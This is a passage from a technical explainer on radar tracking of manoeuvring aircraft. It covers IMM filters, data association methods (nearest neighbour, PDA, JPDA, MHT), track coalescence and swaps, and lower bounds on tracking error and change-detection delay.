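Silbert, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2011), in *Comparing the state estimates of a Kalman filter to a perfect IMM*, repeated the study and found a much smaller improvement. Almost all of it came when the target was not manoeuvring, and they concluded that the 0.5 rule needed revision. The airliner example is consistent with this. Once the turn is under way, the IMM filter trails the aircraft by the same 29 metres as the loose filter alone, and its advantage is in straight flight. The result for Genovese's hard turn differs because one of the models there described the turn itself. An IMM filter probably helps during a manoeuvre mainly when its set includes a model of that manoeuvre, and otherwise helps before and after it.

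A series of benchmarks tested trackers as part of a whole radar system. The simulated radar could point its beam at will, so a tracker with better predictions needed fewer looks at the target. Entrants had to use as few looks as possible while losing no more than 4% of tracks. Blair and Watson (1996), in *Benchmark Problem for Radar Resource Allocation and Tracking Maneuvering Targets*, report the average time between looks in the first round:

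- alpha-beta filter: 0.85 seconds
- Kalman filter: about 1 second
- two-model IMM: 1.3 seconds
- three-model IMM: 1.5 seconds
- three-model IMM that also chose when to look: 2.3 seconds, for about 40 times the computation of the alpha-beta filter

A later round added false detections and other difficulties. Kirubarajan, Bar-Shalom and colleagues reported about 2.5 seconds between looks on that version while staying under the 4% cap, using an IMM filter that weighed all the detections in the gate instead of choosing one.

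These results show that IMM filters save radar time. They are much weaker evidence of reliability, because the cap allowed every entrant to lose up to one track in 25. The 1996 version also defined lost tracks generously, counting a track as lost only when the estimate was more than a beamwidth off in angle or about 2.4 kilometres off in range.

The type of Kalman filter inside the IMM seems to matter less than the choice of motion models. *IMM Filtering Algorithms for a Highly Maneuvering Fighter Aircraft* (2024) simulated turns of 3 to 6 g and found nearly the same accuracy for three Kalman filters that handle the radar's nonlinear measurements differently. The paper attributed this similarity to the radar's precision and high data rate.

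### Slow to notice the end

An IMM filter can take longer to detect the end of a turn than the start. If the airliner straightens out after the fifth scan, the probability of the loose model falls from 0.84 to 0.81, 0.71, 0.59 and 0.47 over the next four scans. It takes 16 seconds to fall below one half, and several more scans to approach its original level.

The filter switches to the loose model faster than it switches back, because the tight model fits a turn very badly, while the loose model's predictions in straight flight are only imprecise. On the third scan of the turn, the loose model fitted the detection about 100 times as well as the tight one. After the turn, the tight model fits at most about 1.5 times as well as the loose one on each scan, so evidence for it accumulates slowly. The turn model caused a similar problem in Genovese's simulations, where the three-model filter had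 twice the velocity error of the single constant-velocity filter just after the 5.6-g turn.

A filter that switches to the most probable motion model, instead of blending the models, responds faster, but its track can jump. *SAFE-IMM* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2025) allows the switch only when the jump would be below a set limit. In the paper's simulations, removing the limit raised the average position error along one axis from 0.18 to 4.9 metres.

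They also tested the method on radar data from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. Their tracker changed an object's track number 37 times, against 105 for a conventional IMM filter and 91 for a version with nonlinear models. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the limit, because they also changed the likelihood and the switching probabilities. All three trackers found only about 40% of the objects, and theirs found slightly fewer than the other two.

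### Motions outside the set

The weaving target in Genovese's table matched none of the models. The IMM filter tracked it no better than the single filters, though little worse, and its probabilities never settled on one model.

The model probabilities don't directly show whether every model fits badly, because they always add up to one. If an aircraft turned far harder than the loose filter allows for, that filter would still get a probability close to one, because the tight filter would fit even worse. A model with a probability of 0.99 therefore fits much better than the others but can still describe the motion poorly. A tracker can check for this with the sum Σ_i f_i c_i, which is unusually small when no model fits.

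Adding models lets the filter cover more kinds of motion, but each one takes probability away from the others and influences their estimates through the mixing. Two models that predict nearly the same position also get nearly the same likelihood, so the filter can hardly use the detections to tell them apart. Three models did better than two in the first benchmark, but Sinha, Kirubarajan and Bar-Shalom found the reverse on a later, more realistic version. Neural versions such as *IMMNet* (2026) combine the IMM filter with components that learn from data.

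### Switching probabilities and hidden manoeuvres

The switching probabilities are the designer's guess about how often targets manoeuvre. With a 4-second scan, Genovese's values imply that straight stretches last 80 seconds on average, far too short for an airliner in cruise. Genovese found that moderate changes to these probabilities had little effect on errors in a hard turn, and that the choice of models mattered more.

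The airliner example suggests that this holds only while the tracker accepts the detections. Suppose the designer sets the chance that a manoeuvre starts on a given scan to 0.005 instead of 0.05, which implies straight stretches of about 13 minutes. On the second scan of the turn, the loose model's probability is 0.10 instead of 0.47. On the third scan, the detection is 318 metres from the combined prediction, outside the 266-metre gate, so the tracker rejects it. If the tracker accepted it, the probability would jump above 0.99, as it does with the original setting. The designer could avoid the rejection by centring the gate on the loose filter's own prediction, but this gate would also be wide in straight flight.

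Small manoeuvres are even harder to detect. Han, Choi and Kong (2026), in *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection*, simulated four space-based optical sensors that tracked a geostationary satellite every minute while it made one short burn. A standard IMM filter detected nearly every burn of 10 m/s. It declared a manoeuvre in 6% of runs with a 1 m/s burn, compared with 11% of runs with no burn. Raising the switching probability from 0.001 to 0.3 doubled the position error in unpowered flight, but no setting made the filter detect the small burns more often than it raised false alarms.

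The standard filter kept track of the satellite after a 1 m/s burn along the orbit. Its position error in the following hour was 1.10 kilometres, almost the same as in unpowered flight. However, it did not flag the manoeuvre, which is a problem for an operator who needs to know that one has happened.

Han and colleagues trace this to the mixing step, which pulls the filter for unpowered flight towards the manoeuvre filter's estimate. The unpowered-flight filter's innovations then stay small and no longer show the burn. The same thing happens with the airliner on the fourth scan, when the tight filter's innovation falls from 302 to 174 metres even though the airliner is still turning.

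To fix this, they run a separate filter for unpowered flight outside the IMM, where mixing cannot affect it, and use its innovations to raise the switching probability. With this change, the tracker detected 80% of the 1 m/s burns along the orbit and declared a false manoeuvre in 3% of burn-free runs. The median delay was 107 minutes.

Setting the separate filter's threshold involves the same trade-off as with the older detectors. A looser threshold cut the delay to 52 minutes and raised detection to 96%, but false declarations rose from 2% to 22% in 50 burn-free runs. A stricter one produced no false declarations but caught only 18% of the burns.

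## How does a tracker come to follow the wrong object?

The filters described so far assume that every detection in the gate came from the aircraft. Primary radar does not identify which object produced each detection, so the tracker has to choose among them mainly by how close each is to the aircraft's predicted position. A poor prediction can therefore lead the tracker to choose the wrong detection, which makes the next prediction worse.

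*The probabilistic data association filter* (Bar-Shalom, Daum and Huang, 2009) divides methods for assigning measurements to tracks into hard and soft ones. A hard method picks the single most likely assignment and updates the track as if it were certain. A soft method averages over the possible assignments.

### The gate

Every method starts with the gate, which admits a detection if its normalised innovation squared, n²/S, is below a threshold g. When the radar measures two coordinates, the gate is an ellipse and a genuine detection falls inside it with probability 1 − e^(−g/2). Raising the threshold from 9.21 to 13.82 increases the share of genuine detections admitted from 99% to 99.9%, but it also makes the gate's area 50% larger and so admits 50% more clutter.

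These percentages hold only while the covariance is accurate, which it isn't for a turning aircraft. In an otherwise empty sky, the tight airliner filter (s_a = 0.5 m/s²) coasted from the third scan of the turn until the tracker dropped the track on the sixth. Suppose instead that the radar produces, on average, one false detection per kilometre along the line of the example on each scan. The gates on the third to sixth scans cover about two kilometres in total, so they contain about two false detections on average, and the chance that all four are empty is about one in seven. Otherwise the track picks up a false detection, the count of misses restarts, and the tracker keeps a track that no longer follows the aircraft.

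### Taking the nearest detection

The simplest hard method is the nearest-neighbour filter, which updates the track with the detection closest to the prediction and ignores the rest. Li and Bar-Shalom (1996), in *Tracking in Clutter With Nearest Neighbor Filters*, called it the most common algorithm then in use for tracking in clutter. They worked out how often it picks correctly. If m is the number of false detections expected within one standard deviation of the prediction, and the radar measures two coordinates, the nearest detection is the target's own with a probability of about

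P_D/(1 + 2m),

where P_D is the probability that the radar detects the target at all.

For one set of values that they describe as typical, P_D = 0.7 and m = 0.3, their formulas give a 44% chance of using the right detection, a 54% chance of using a false one and a 2% chance of finding nothing in the gate. In clear air, an update reduces the expected squared error. Here the average update increases it by about 27% of the clear-air reduction, because the false detections add more error than the genuine ones remove. The filter's covariance still shrinks by 98% of the clear-air reduction, because the filter treats every detection it uses as genuine.

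This calculation is exact only for the first scan, when the prediction is still sound. Li and Bar-Shalom extended it to later scans by approximation and compared it with 500 simulated runs. It closely matched both the real error and the filter's own estimate of its error until the real error was so large that the track was already lost.

When there are several tracks, the nearest-neighbour rule can assign one detection to two of them. Global nearest neighbour avoids this by assigning each detection to at most one track and choosing the set of pairings with the smallest total distance. It still commits to one set of pairings, and the tracker does not go back to correct a wrong one.

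### Weighing every detection

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975), in *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association*, proposed using all the detections in the gate, each weighted by the probability that it came from the target. In a common form of probabilistic data association (PDA), λ is the clutter density, P_G is the probability that a genuine detection falls inside the gate, and n_i is the innovation of detection i. For one coordinate, the steps are:

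- score of detection i: g_i = P_D·exp(−n_i²/2S) / (λ√(2πS))
- score of "none of them": g₀ = 1 − P_D·P_G
- weights: w_i = g_i/(g₀ + Σ_j g_j), and w₀ = g₀/(g₀ + Σ_j g_j)
- combined innovation: n = Σ_i w_i n_i
- update: x = x′ + K₁n, and v = v′ + K₂n
- variance: P = (1 − K₁)P′ + K₁²(w₀S + Σ_i w_i n_i² − n²)

The last term raises the variance when the detections disagree or when the target may have gone undetected.

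In the tight airliner filter, for example, the innovations have a standard deviation of 66 metres. The radar detects the aircraft 90% of the time, and λ is 0.001 per metre. Two detections arrive on the same side of the prediction, 20 and 120 metres away. The near one scores 5.20, the far one scores 1.04, and the possibility that neither came from the aircraft scores 0.10. Dividing by the total of 6.34 gives weights of 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02. The combined innovation is 0.82 × 20 + 0.16 × 120, or about 36 metres.

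If the aircraft is flying straight, this is a sensible compromise. If it has begun to turn and the far detection is the real one, the innovation should have been 120 metres. The filter multiplies the innovation by its gain of 0.43, so the position estimate moves 16 metres instead of 52. The stated error rises only from 33 to 37 metres. The weights are correct for an aircraft that follows the straight-line model, but the calculation doesn't allow for a turn.

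The answer depends little on knowing the clutter density. Bar-Shalom and Tse assumed the tracker did not know it, and their original formula uses the number of detections in the gate instead. In this example, that formula gives weights of 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08, and an innovation of 34 metres.

PDA takes little computation. By their count, it needs as many computer instructions as the standard filter when one detection is in the gate, 1.4 times as many with two and 1.8 times as many with four. They also noted that the method, as they developed it, suited only targets that do not manoeuvre.

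### How turns and clutter make each other worse

The second scan of the airliner's turn shows why. The aircraft's detection is 181 metres from the prediction. Even if it is the only detection in the gate, PDA gives it a weight of only 0.57, because a missed aircraft and a false detection would explain the data almost as well. The table compares this scan with one that also has a false detection, 20 metres from the prediction on the side the aircraft is turning towards.

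| | Aircraft's detection only | With a false detection at 20 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on the aircraft's detection | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Combined innovation | 103 m | 24 m |
| Gate on the third scan, either side | 261 m | 204 m |
| Aircraft's distance from the third prediction | 379 m | 424 m |

With one detection, the PDA filter widens its gate from 200 to 261 metres to allow for possible error, which an ordinary Kalman filter would not do. But because the PDA filter gives the detection only partial weight, it also falls further behind, and the aircraft is still outside the gate. When the false detection is added, the filter barely corrects its course and barely widens its gate, because that detection is consistent with straight flight. At this clutter density, about one scan in three has at least one false detection somewhere in the gate.

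A looser filter reduces the first problem. With s_a at 5 m/s², the detections at 20 and 120 metres get weights of 0.61 and 0.37, and the position estimate moves 47 metres. But the gate is also wider, and contains an average of 0.7 false detections per scan instead of 0.4. These add uncertainty, which widens the next gate and lets in more false detections.

Designers can run PDA inside each filter of an IMM, so that the loose filter's weights count for more once a turn starts. The benchmark entry that kept a radar's looks 2.5 seconds apart used this method. The aircraft's detections must still make the loose filter more probable, and clutter near the straight-line prediction hinders this.

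### How long a track survives in clutter

Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated a target seen by two sensors that measured only angles. They ran each case 50 times for 100 samples and counted a track as lost if the true detection was outside the gate of at least one sensor for at least the last 20 samples. With an average of 2.25 false detections in the standard filter's gate, the nearest-neighbour filter lost about 40% of its tracks. PDA tracked reliably with two false detections per gate, and its average error with 2.25 was only moderately larger than with none.

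If the risk of loss were the same at every sample, a 40% loss over 100 samples would mean an average track life of about 200 samples, or about 13 minutes for a radar that scans every four seconds. The 50 runs are enough to establish the difference between the two filters, but too few to measure a small loss rate. A filter that loses one track in 25 on average would have about a one in eight chance of losing none in 50 runs.

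Simulation was necessary because the PDA covariance depends on which detections arrive, so no one can compute it exactly in advance. In *Stability evaluation and track life of the PDAF for tracking in clutter*, Li and Bar-Shalom (1991) replaced the terms that depend on the data with their expected values. This gives a recursion for the average covariance that a designer can run before collecting any data. The recursion describes both the steady level of the error and how the error grows while a track is diverging. Li and Bar-Shalom also used the number of detections in the gate to study how long a track lasts.

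A filter can follow its target for longer than another filter and still be less accurate. *LMMSE Filtering in Feedback Systems with White Random Modes* (2012) compared three filters over 1,000 simulated runs at a range of clutter densities. The nearest-neighbour filter was always the first to lose its target, and up to that point probabilistic data association (PDA) had the smallest errors. In heavy clutter, the longest-lived tracks came from a linear filter that averaged the detections in its window. PDA gives more weight to detections near its prediction, so once the prediction is off, it weights false detections more heavily than the real one. The paper also warns against judging trackers by mean squared error alone, because after a loss the error measures only how far the track has wandered.

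No filter can track a target in arbitrarily dense clutter. Bar-Shalom and Tse took this as obvious, and described the value of probabilistic data association (PDA) as extending the range of clutter densities in which tracking is reliable.

### Two tracks that share detections

PDA treats every detection except the target's own as random clutter. This assumption fails when a second aircraft is nearby, because its detections arrive on nearly every scan and move as an aircraft would. Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) handles this by listing every way of matching tracks to detections in which each detection goes to at most one track. It scores each matching, then weights each detection for a track by adding up the scores of the matchings that pair the two.

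Suppose two aircraft fly side by side at different heights, and a primary radar that does not measure height reports both. The tracker predicts that they are 100 metres apart. The detections are 30 and 90 metres from track A's predicted position, in the direction of track B. The filter and clutter are the same as before. There are seven possible matchings, and the most likely one, which pairs each track with the detection nearer to it, gets 76% of the total score.

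| Method | Track A's weight on its nearer detection | Track B's weight on its nearer detection | Distance between tracks after the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct association known | 1 | 1 | 83 m |
| JPDA | 0.78 | 0.78 | 73 m |
| Separate PDA for each track | 0.69 | 0.63 | 66 m |

JPDA does better than separate PDA filters because it takes into account that a detection from aircraft B cannot also come from aircraft A. Both methods still pull the tracks together, since each track gives some weight to the other aircraft's detection. Over many scans this can merge the tracks, which engineers call track coalescence.

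Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking*, show why merged tracks can stay merged. If two tracks have identical predictions, JPDA gives them identical updates, whatever the detections are. In their simplest example, one target is at −1 and the other at +1, and the sensor reports both positions without error. Each track gives each detection a weight of one half, so both tracks end up at zero, where there is no target. *Marginal multi-Bernoulli filters* (2012) describes the same effect in terms of a probability distribution with two peaks, one for each target, which the standard JPDA filter replaces with a single bell curve centred between them. *Joint Probabilistic Data Association-Feedback Particle Filter for Multiple Target Tracking Applications* (2013) notes that the tracks tend to stay merged even after the targets have moved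 apart.

JPDA's computing time also grows quickly with the number of targets. Kropfreiter and colleagues simulated groups of targets that converged on one point and separated again, over 300 one-second steps. The table gives their JPDA program's running times and the number of possible matchings when there are as many detections as tracks.

| Targets | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
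| Possible matchings | 13,327 | 130,922 | 1.4 million | 17.6 million |
| Median running time | 1.4 s | 4.5 s | 17 s | 84 s |
| Longest running time | 3.4 s | 18 s | 2,758 s | 9,459 s |

Gating normally limits the number of matchings by splitting the tracks into small independent groups, but this fails when all the targets are in each other's gates. With nine targets, the average run took 2,953 seconds, about ten times as long as the events it was tracking. A faster program would handle only one or two more targets, because each extra target multiplies the number of matchings by about ten.

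### Waiting before deciding

When either of two detections could belong to a track, multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) delays the choice between them. It continues the track both ways, uses later detections to judge which was right, and reports the most probable complete history.

The difficulty is the number of branches. Bar-Shalom and Tse calculated it for the simplest version, which splits the track at every extra detection. If each gate contains half a false detection on average, the number of branches settles at about two. With 1.5 false detections, it grows without limit, reaching about 170 after ten scans and 10,000 after twenty. Practical MHT programs discard unlikely branches and keep only a short window of scans, then make a final choice about the oldest one. Kropfreiter and colleagues tested a version with a five-scan window. For a radar that scans every four seconds, that is 20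 seconds, in which the airliner flies 2.5 kilometres. Anyone who uses the track sooner is relying on a choice that the tracker may still reverse.

Keeping the right branch does not help if its motion model is wrong. In the airliner's turn, one branch would use the aircraft's real detection on the second scan and ignore the false one, but with the tight filter it would still lose the aircraft on the third. An MHT tracker therefore also needs a manoeuvre model in its branches, and each added model multiplies the number of branches.

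MHT also has a bias of its own when targets are close, because it commits to one association in the end. Suppose two targets are a distance d apart, measured in standard deviations of the sensor's error. The tracker gives the left-hand detection to the left-hand target every time, although noise sometimes puts them the other way round. Kropfreiter and colleagues show that the average distance between the estimates is then d + 2Δ, where

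Δ = e^(−d²/4)/√π − d·Q(d/√2),

and Q(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds y. For a radar with 50-metre errors, targets 50 metres apart appear 70 metres apart on average, while targets 150 metres apart appear at almost exactly the right distance. Engineers call this track repulsion. The formula describes a simplified case with two stationary targets and a single pair of detections, but the same bias appeared in the simulations with moving targets.

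### Comparing the methods

*The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups* (2021) gives the usual view that nearest neighbour needs little computation but is fragile in clutter, multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) is robust but needs a great deal of computation, and probabilistic data association (PDA) is a good balance. For a long time there was little evidence to rank them more finely, and *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* remarked on how few performance comparisons the literature contained.

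Kropfreiter and colleagues tested five methods on 1,000 simulated runs of each scenario. The sensor had 10-metre errors, detected each target half the time and produced ten false detections per scan over a square 1.5 kilometres wide. In one scenario, two targets approached to within 10 metres of each other, flew in parallel for 100 steps and separated. The JPDA tracks merged and took up to about 40 steps to separate again. The MHT tracks stayed too far apart while the targets were close. When the targets started out close together, JPDA and its two variants set up one track for both until they separated, while MHT set up two.

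The variants JPDA* and set JPDA largely stopped the merging. JPDA* does this by discarding some of the possible matchings, which makes it less accurate when clutter and missed detections are frequent. Set JPDA estimates the positions as a group, without regard to which target is which, so it needs a further step to keep each track's number consistent.

Belief propagation did best overall. It approximates the JPDA weights by passing numbers back and forth between tracks and detections until the numbers settle, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of targets. It showed no repulsion and little merging, partly because the approximation favours the most likely matching more than the evidence warrants, which keeps the tracks apart. The paper acknowledges that the method therefore understates its uncertainty.

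The simulations made tracking easier for every method in two ways. The trackers were given the sensor's true error, detection rate and clutter density, and the sensor never merged two targets into one detection, however close they were. A real radar often merges two close aircraft. One track can then take the merged detection while the other continues on prediction alone or follows clutter, or both tracks can take it and merge. Camera-based trackers have a similar problem when one object hides another, and some, such as *PKF* (2024), also use PDA.

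### How two tracks swap

The comparison also left out swaps, because it measured only position errors, missed targets and false targets, which stay the same when two tracks exchange objects.

A swap usually begins when the tracker pairs detections with the wrong tracks. If two predictions are a distance d apart and each detection scatters around its own prediction with standard deviation s, the wrong pairing fits better than the right one with probability Q(d/(√2·s)). For the tight airliner filter, with s at 66 metres, this probability is 30% at 50 metres, 14% at 100 metres and under 2% at 200 metres. One wrong pairing seldom causes a swap, because each track keeps most of its old velocity and the next detections pull it back.

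The risk of confusing two aircraft depends on how long they stay close. Two airliners that cross at right angles at 125 m/s are within 200 metres of each other for about two seconds, less than one scan. If their courses differ by only 10 degrees, this lasts 18 seconds, or four to five scans, and the tracker must then tell them apart by a velocity difference of only 22 m/s. The tight filter estimates that difference to within about 5 m/s, so it can usually keep each track on the right aircraft. The loose filter's error is about 24 m/s, larger than the difference. Process noise that helps a tracker follow a turn therefore also makes it more likely to confuse two aircraft on similar courses.

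The tight filter can swap tracks when the aircraft do turn. Suppose two aircraft converge, fly close together for a few scans and then turn away without crossing. A straight-line model predicts that they will cross, so the tracker tends to match each track to the aircraft leaving on the far side, and the tracks swap. Hard methods can make the opposite error when the aircraft cross. As Kropfreiter and colleagues explain, repulsion makes the estimated tracks "bounce" off each other more often than they cross, and each track then follows the other's aircraft. Merged JPDA tracks can end up on either aircraft when the two separate, because both tracks have the same estimate and no record of which aircraft each was following.

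When two aircraft stay closer together than the radar's error for long enough, the detections are practically the same whether the aircraft cross or turn away from each other. No association method can then tell from position data alone which aircraft is which. A transponder code, or another feature that differs between the two aircraft, can distinguish them if the sensor measures it after they separate. Without such a measurement, the tracker can only choose the more probable labels, and new detections do not reduce the chance that it chose wrongly.

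## How accurate can any tracker be?

No tracking method can tell two aircraft apart if their detections overlap for long enough, and theorists have worked out more general limits. The useful ones for a manoeuvring target rest on very different assumptions. They are the minimum average error, the minimum delay before a tracker can detect a turn, and how far the target can move between detections.

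### A floor under the average error

The posterior Cramér-Rao bound is a lower limit on the mean squared error of any estimator, given a statistical model of the motion and the sensor. The ordinary Cramér-Rao bound applies to a fixed unknown quantity. Tracking needs the posterior version, which Van Trees derived for random quantities, because an aircraft's position keeps changing in ways that the model treats as random.

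The bound uses an information matrix J, which measures how precisely the model and the detections so far determine the state. Its inverse is the floor, so no estimator's mean squared position error can be smaller than the position entry of J⁻¹. Tichavský, Muravchik and Nehorai (1998), in *Posterior Cramér–Rao Bounds for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Filtering*, showed how to update J from one scan to the next without storing the whole history:

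J_new = D₂₂ − D₂₁(J + D₁₁)⁻¹D₁₂.

If p(x_new | x) is the probability density of the next state given the present one, and p(z | x_new) is the density of the next detection, the terms are:

- D₁₁ = E[−∂²/∂x² ln p(x_new | x)]
- D₁₂ = E[−∂²/∂x∂x_new ln p(x_new | x)], and D₂₁ is its transpose
- D₂₂ = E[−∂²/∂x_new² (ln p(x_new | x) + ln p(z | x_new))]

E is an average over every flight and every set of detections that the model allows, weighted by probability.

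The recursion is easiest to follow when the state is a single number. Suppose a position changes between scans by a random step of variance q, and the radar reports it with an error of variance s_w². Both densities are Gaussian, so D₁₁ = 1/q, D₁₂ = −1/q and D₂₂ = 1/q + 1/s_w². Putting these into the recursion and simplifying gives

J_new = 1/(1/J + q) + 1/s_w².

The Kalman filter does the same sum. It predicts a variance P′ = P + q, and its update, P_new = P′s_w²/(P′ + s_w²), is the same as 1/P_new = 1/P′ + 1/s_w². So J is simply 1/P at every scan. With several coordinates the recursion becomes

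J_new = (FJ⁻¹Fᵀ + Q)⁻¹ + HᵀR⁻¹H,

where F is the matrix that moves the state forward, Q is the covariance of the process noise, H picks out what the radar measures and R is the covariance of the radar's error. This is again the Kalman covariance, written as its inverse. In a linear Gaussian model the Kalman filter therefore reaches the bound exactly, as Tichavský and colleagues point out.

The errors that the earlier airliner filters calculated for their own straight-flight tracking are therefore also lower limits on any tracker's error. If pilots accelerated at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², no tracker using that radar could average better than 33 metres in position and 3.5 m/s in velocity. At 5 m/s², the limits are 45 metres and 17 m/s. Tracking for longer doesn't lower them, because J settles to a constant once each scan adds as much information as the random motion removes.

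Engineers use the bound mainly to check whether a requirement is realistic. A 25-metre specification for this radar would fail the check under either assumption about the motion. A requirement that passes the check may still be unachievable.

In *A particle filter approach to approximate posterior Cramér-Rao lower bound*, Tulsyan, Huang and colleagues (2013) note that the 1998 recursion assumes the noise is independent from scan to scan, with known distributions, and that the radar detects the target every time and reports nothing else. Even then, the averages in the recursion rarely have a closed form when the model is nonlinear, and simulating them normally requires the target's true path, which engineers seldom have outside simulations. They instead estimate the averages from recorded detections using a particle filter, which represents a probability distribution with many weighted samples.

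A turn breaks the assumption that noise is independent from scan to scan. Wang and Shen (2018), in *Posterior Cramér-Rao Bounds for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Filtering with Finitely Correlated Noise*, derived an approximate recursion for the bound when noise persists over several scans. In both of their tracking examples, the new bound differed significantly from the bound that assumes independent noise, enough to change how many sensors a designer would need for a given accuracy.

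### Missed detections and clutter

Later versions of the bound account for missed and false detections. The usual method multiplies the radar's term, HᵀR⁻¹H, by an information reduction factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.7 means that a scan provides, on average, 70% as much information as one in which the radar is certain to detect the target and reports no false detections. If there are only missed detections, the factor equals the probability of detection. With clutter, it also depends on how many false detections fall within the radar's measurement error of the target.

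For the clutter described in the previous section, with 90% detection and one false detection per kilometre, numerical integration gives a factor of about 0.7. The table shows the lower bound on the airliner's position error under each of the two assumptions about random acceleration.

| Radar | s_a = 0.5 m/s² | s_a = 5 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detects every time, no clutter | 33 m | 45 m |
| Detects 90% of the time, no clutter | 34 m | 48 m |
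| Detects 90% of the time, one false detection per km | 38 m | 53 m |

By this measure, clutter adds only a few metres of error. But at the same density, a single false detection near the straight-line prediction stopped a tracker from following the turning airliner. The bound averages over flights that obey the motion model, and false detections do little harm in nearly all of them.

The radar model can be as misleading as the motion model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved PCRLB for radar tracking in clutter with geometry-dependent target measurement uncertainty*, note that most versions of the error floor hold the measurement error constant wherever the target is. For an ordinary radar, with transmitter and receiver in one place, the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so in their model doubling the distance quadruples the angular error and increases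 the sideways position error eightfold. If the radar's false-alarm probability is one in a million and it detects a target 90% of the time at one distance, by their formula it detects the target 22% of the time at twice that distance. A floor calculated for one range therefore shouldn't be quoted for another.

Shi and colleagues also found an effect in the opposite direction. Error and detection probability depend on where the target is, so they provide a little information about its position. A bound that ignores this information is somewhat too high, so in principle a tracker could beat it.

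### Targets that switch between motions

A target that flies straight and then turns needs a bound for switching models, the kind of model behind the IMM filter. The natural approach is to list every possible sequence of models, calculate the ordinary bound for each one and average the results by probability:

floor = Σ_i P(sequence i) · J(sequence i)⁻¹.

There are soon too many sequences to list, so in practice engineers sample them.

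The more serious problem is that each term in the sum is a lower bound on the error of an estimator that knows the sequence, and so knows at which scan the turn began, whereas a real tracker has to work that out. On the second scan of the airliner's turn, the IMM filter's position was 63 metres behind the aircraft, while a filter already set for the turn was 23 metres behind. The averaged bound doesn't include that difference. In *The Marginal Enumeration Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bound for Jump Markov Systems*, Fritsche, Orguner and colleagues (2014) say the averaged bound is often overoptimistic and cannot predict the performance a tracker can attain. Hernandez, Ristic and colleagues had reached much the same view in *Performance measure for Markovian switching systems using best-fitting Gaussian distributions*, and proposed instead a measure built on Gaussian approximations of the switching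 system.

A bound that doesn't assume the sequence is known can still be overoptimistic. Svensson (2010), in *On the Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bound for Markovian Switching Systems*, calculated one accurately by simulation and found it even more overoptimistic than the rough approximations used in earlier work. Fritsche and colleagues then derived a version that is always at least as high as the averaged bound, but proved that the two are identical when the models are linear and Gaussian, as in the airliner example. Their improvement comes from handling nonlinearity better and doesn't solve the problem of the unknown sequence.

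### How close do real filters come?

A filter can reach the lowest achievable error when its model is linear, Gaussian and correct. The IMM filter comes close to that minimum in straight flight, with a stated error of 36 metres against 33 for an estimator built on the assumption that the aircraft will fly straight. When the motion changes, its error rises further above the minimum for a few scans.

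There is little published evidence on switching targets. Fritsche and colleagues compared two filters with three lower bounds on the error over 5,000 simulated runs of a standard test problem. An IMM filter had the largest error. A multiple-model particle filter did better because it handles the nonlinear motion, but its error was still above all three bounds. The test problem involves tracking a single number rather than an aircraft, and its sensor is very poor, with an error 10 to 20 times the size of the random motion between readings. The same ordering probably holds for radar, but there is little reason to expect gaps of the same size.

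The gap between a tracker's error and the bound also doesn't show how much the tracker could improve. If the bound is too optimistic, no tracker could close the whole gap. The same is true if the bound is calculated from information that a tracker wouldn't have. *Robust Filtering* (2025), a thesis on filters that cope with faulty sensors, calculates its bound as if the start and duration of each sensor fault were known perfectly in advance. This bound is a fair standard for comparing filters, but no filter should be expected to reach it.

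### Why the average can mislead

The 33-metre bound applies to the error averaged over flights, weighted by their probability under the model, so the error on a single flight can be lower or higher. The tight filter's actual error is about 30 metres in perfectly straight flight, slightly below the bound, and far above it in a turn. Under the tight model, the airliner's 6.5 m/s² is an acceleration of 13 standard deviations, repeated in nearly the same direction at every scan. The model gives such a turn practically no probability, so the turn adds practically nothing to the average, and the bound is 33 metres whether or not the filter would lose the aircraft.

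For civil traffic, an engineer can measure how often and how hard airliners turn and put that into the model, so that the average bound describes a real population of flights. The average stops being informative when the pilot has a reason to be hard to follow. Such a pilot chooses manoeuvres deliberately, and may well choose ones that are rare in the model. Past flights are then weak evidence about the next one, and the bound applies to a different population.

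Track loss is the other weak point. Suppose 99 tracks in 100 have an error of 33 metres and the hundredth is 1.6 kilometres from its aircraft. The root-mean-square error is then about 163 metres, five times the bound. If the evaluator leaves out lost tracks, the error is 33 metres and the tracker appears to reach the bound. So a claim that a tracker performs close to the bound means little unless the reader knows how the evaluator counted lost tracks.

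Swaps are even harder to see. The 1998 recursion assumes that every detection comes from the target, so a swap can't occur in its model. Later versions for several targets in clutter account for uncertainty about the source of each detection by reducing the information in each scan, but they still give a lower bound on position error, which a swap doesn't change.

### How soon can a tracker notice a turn?

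The averaged bound leaves out the time needed to detect that the target's motion has changed. Statisticians have studied that delay separately, as quickest change detection, since early work on factory quality control.

The standard problem has a series of independent readings. Before some unknown moment they follow one probability density, f₀, and afterwards another, f₁. An observer wants to raise an alarm soon after the change but seldom before it. These aims conflict, so the theory fixes the average time between false alarms, g, and asks how short the delay can be. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, measured the delay in the worst case, over every possible moment of change and every possible run of earlier readings. For large g, the delay is at least about

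ln(g)/I,

where I is the average of ln(f₁/f₀) over readings taken after the change. I measures how much evidence of the change one reading provides.

A procedure that reaches this limit, called CuSum, already existed. It keeps a running total W and updates it at each reading x:

W = max(0, W + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))).

Readings that fit the new behaviour increase the running total W, and readings that fit the old behaviour reduce it, though never below zero. The observer raises the alarm when W passes a threshold. Lorden proved that this procedure, CuSum, is optimal in the limit of rare false alarms, and Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by the same criterion (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*).

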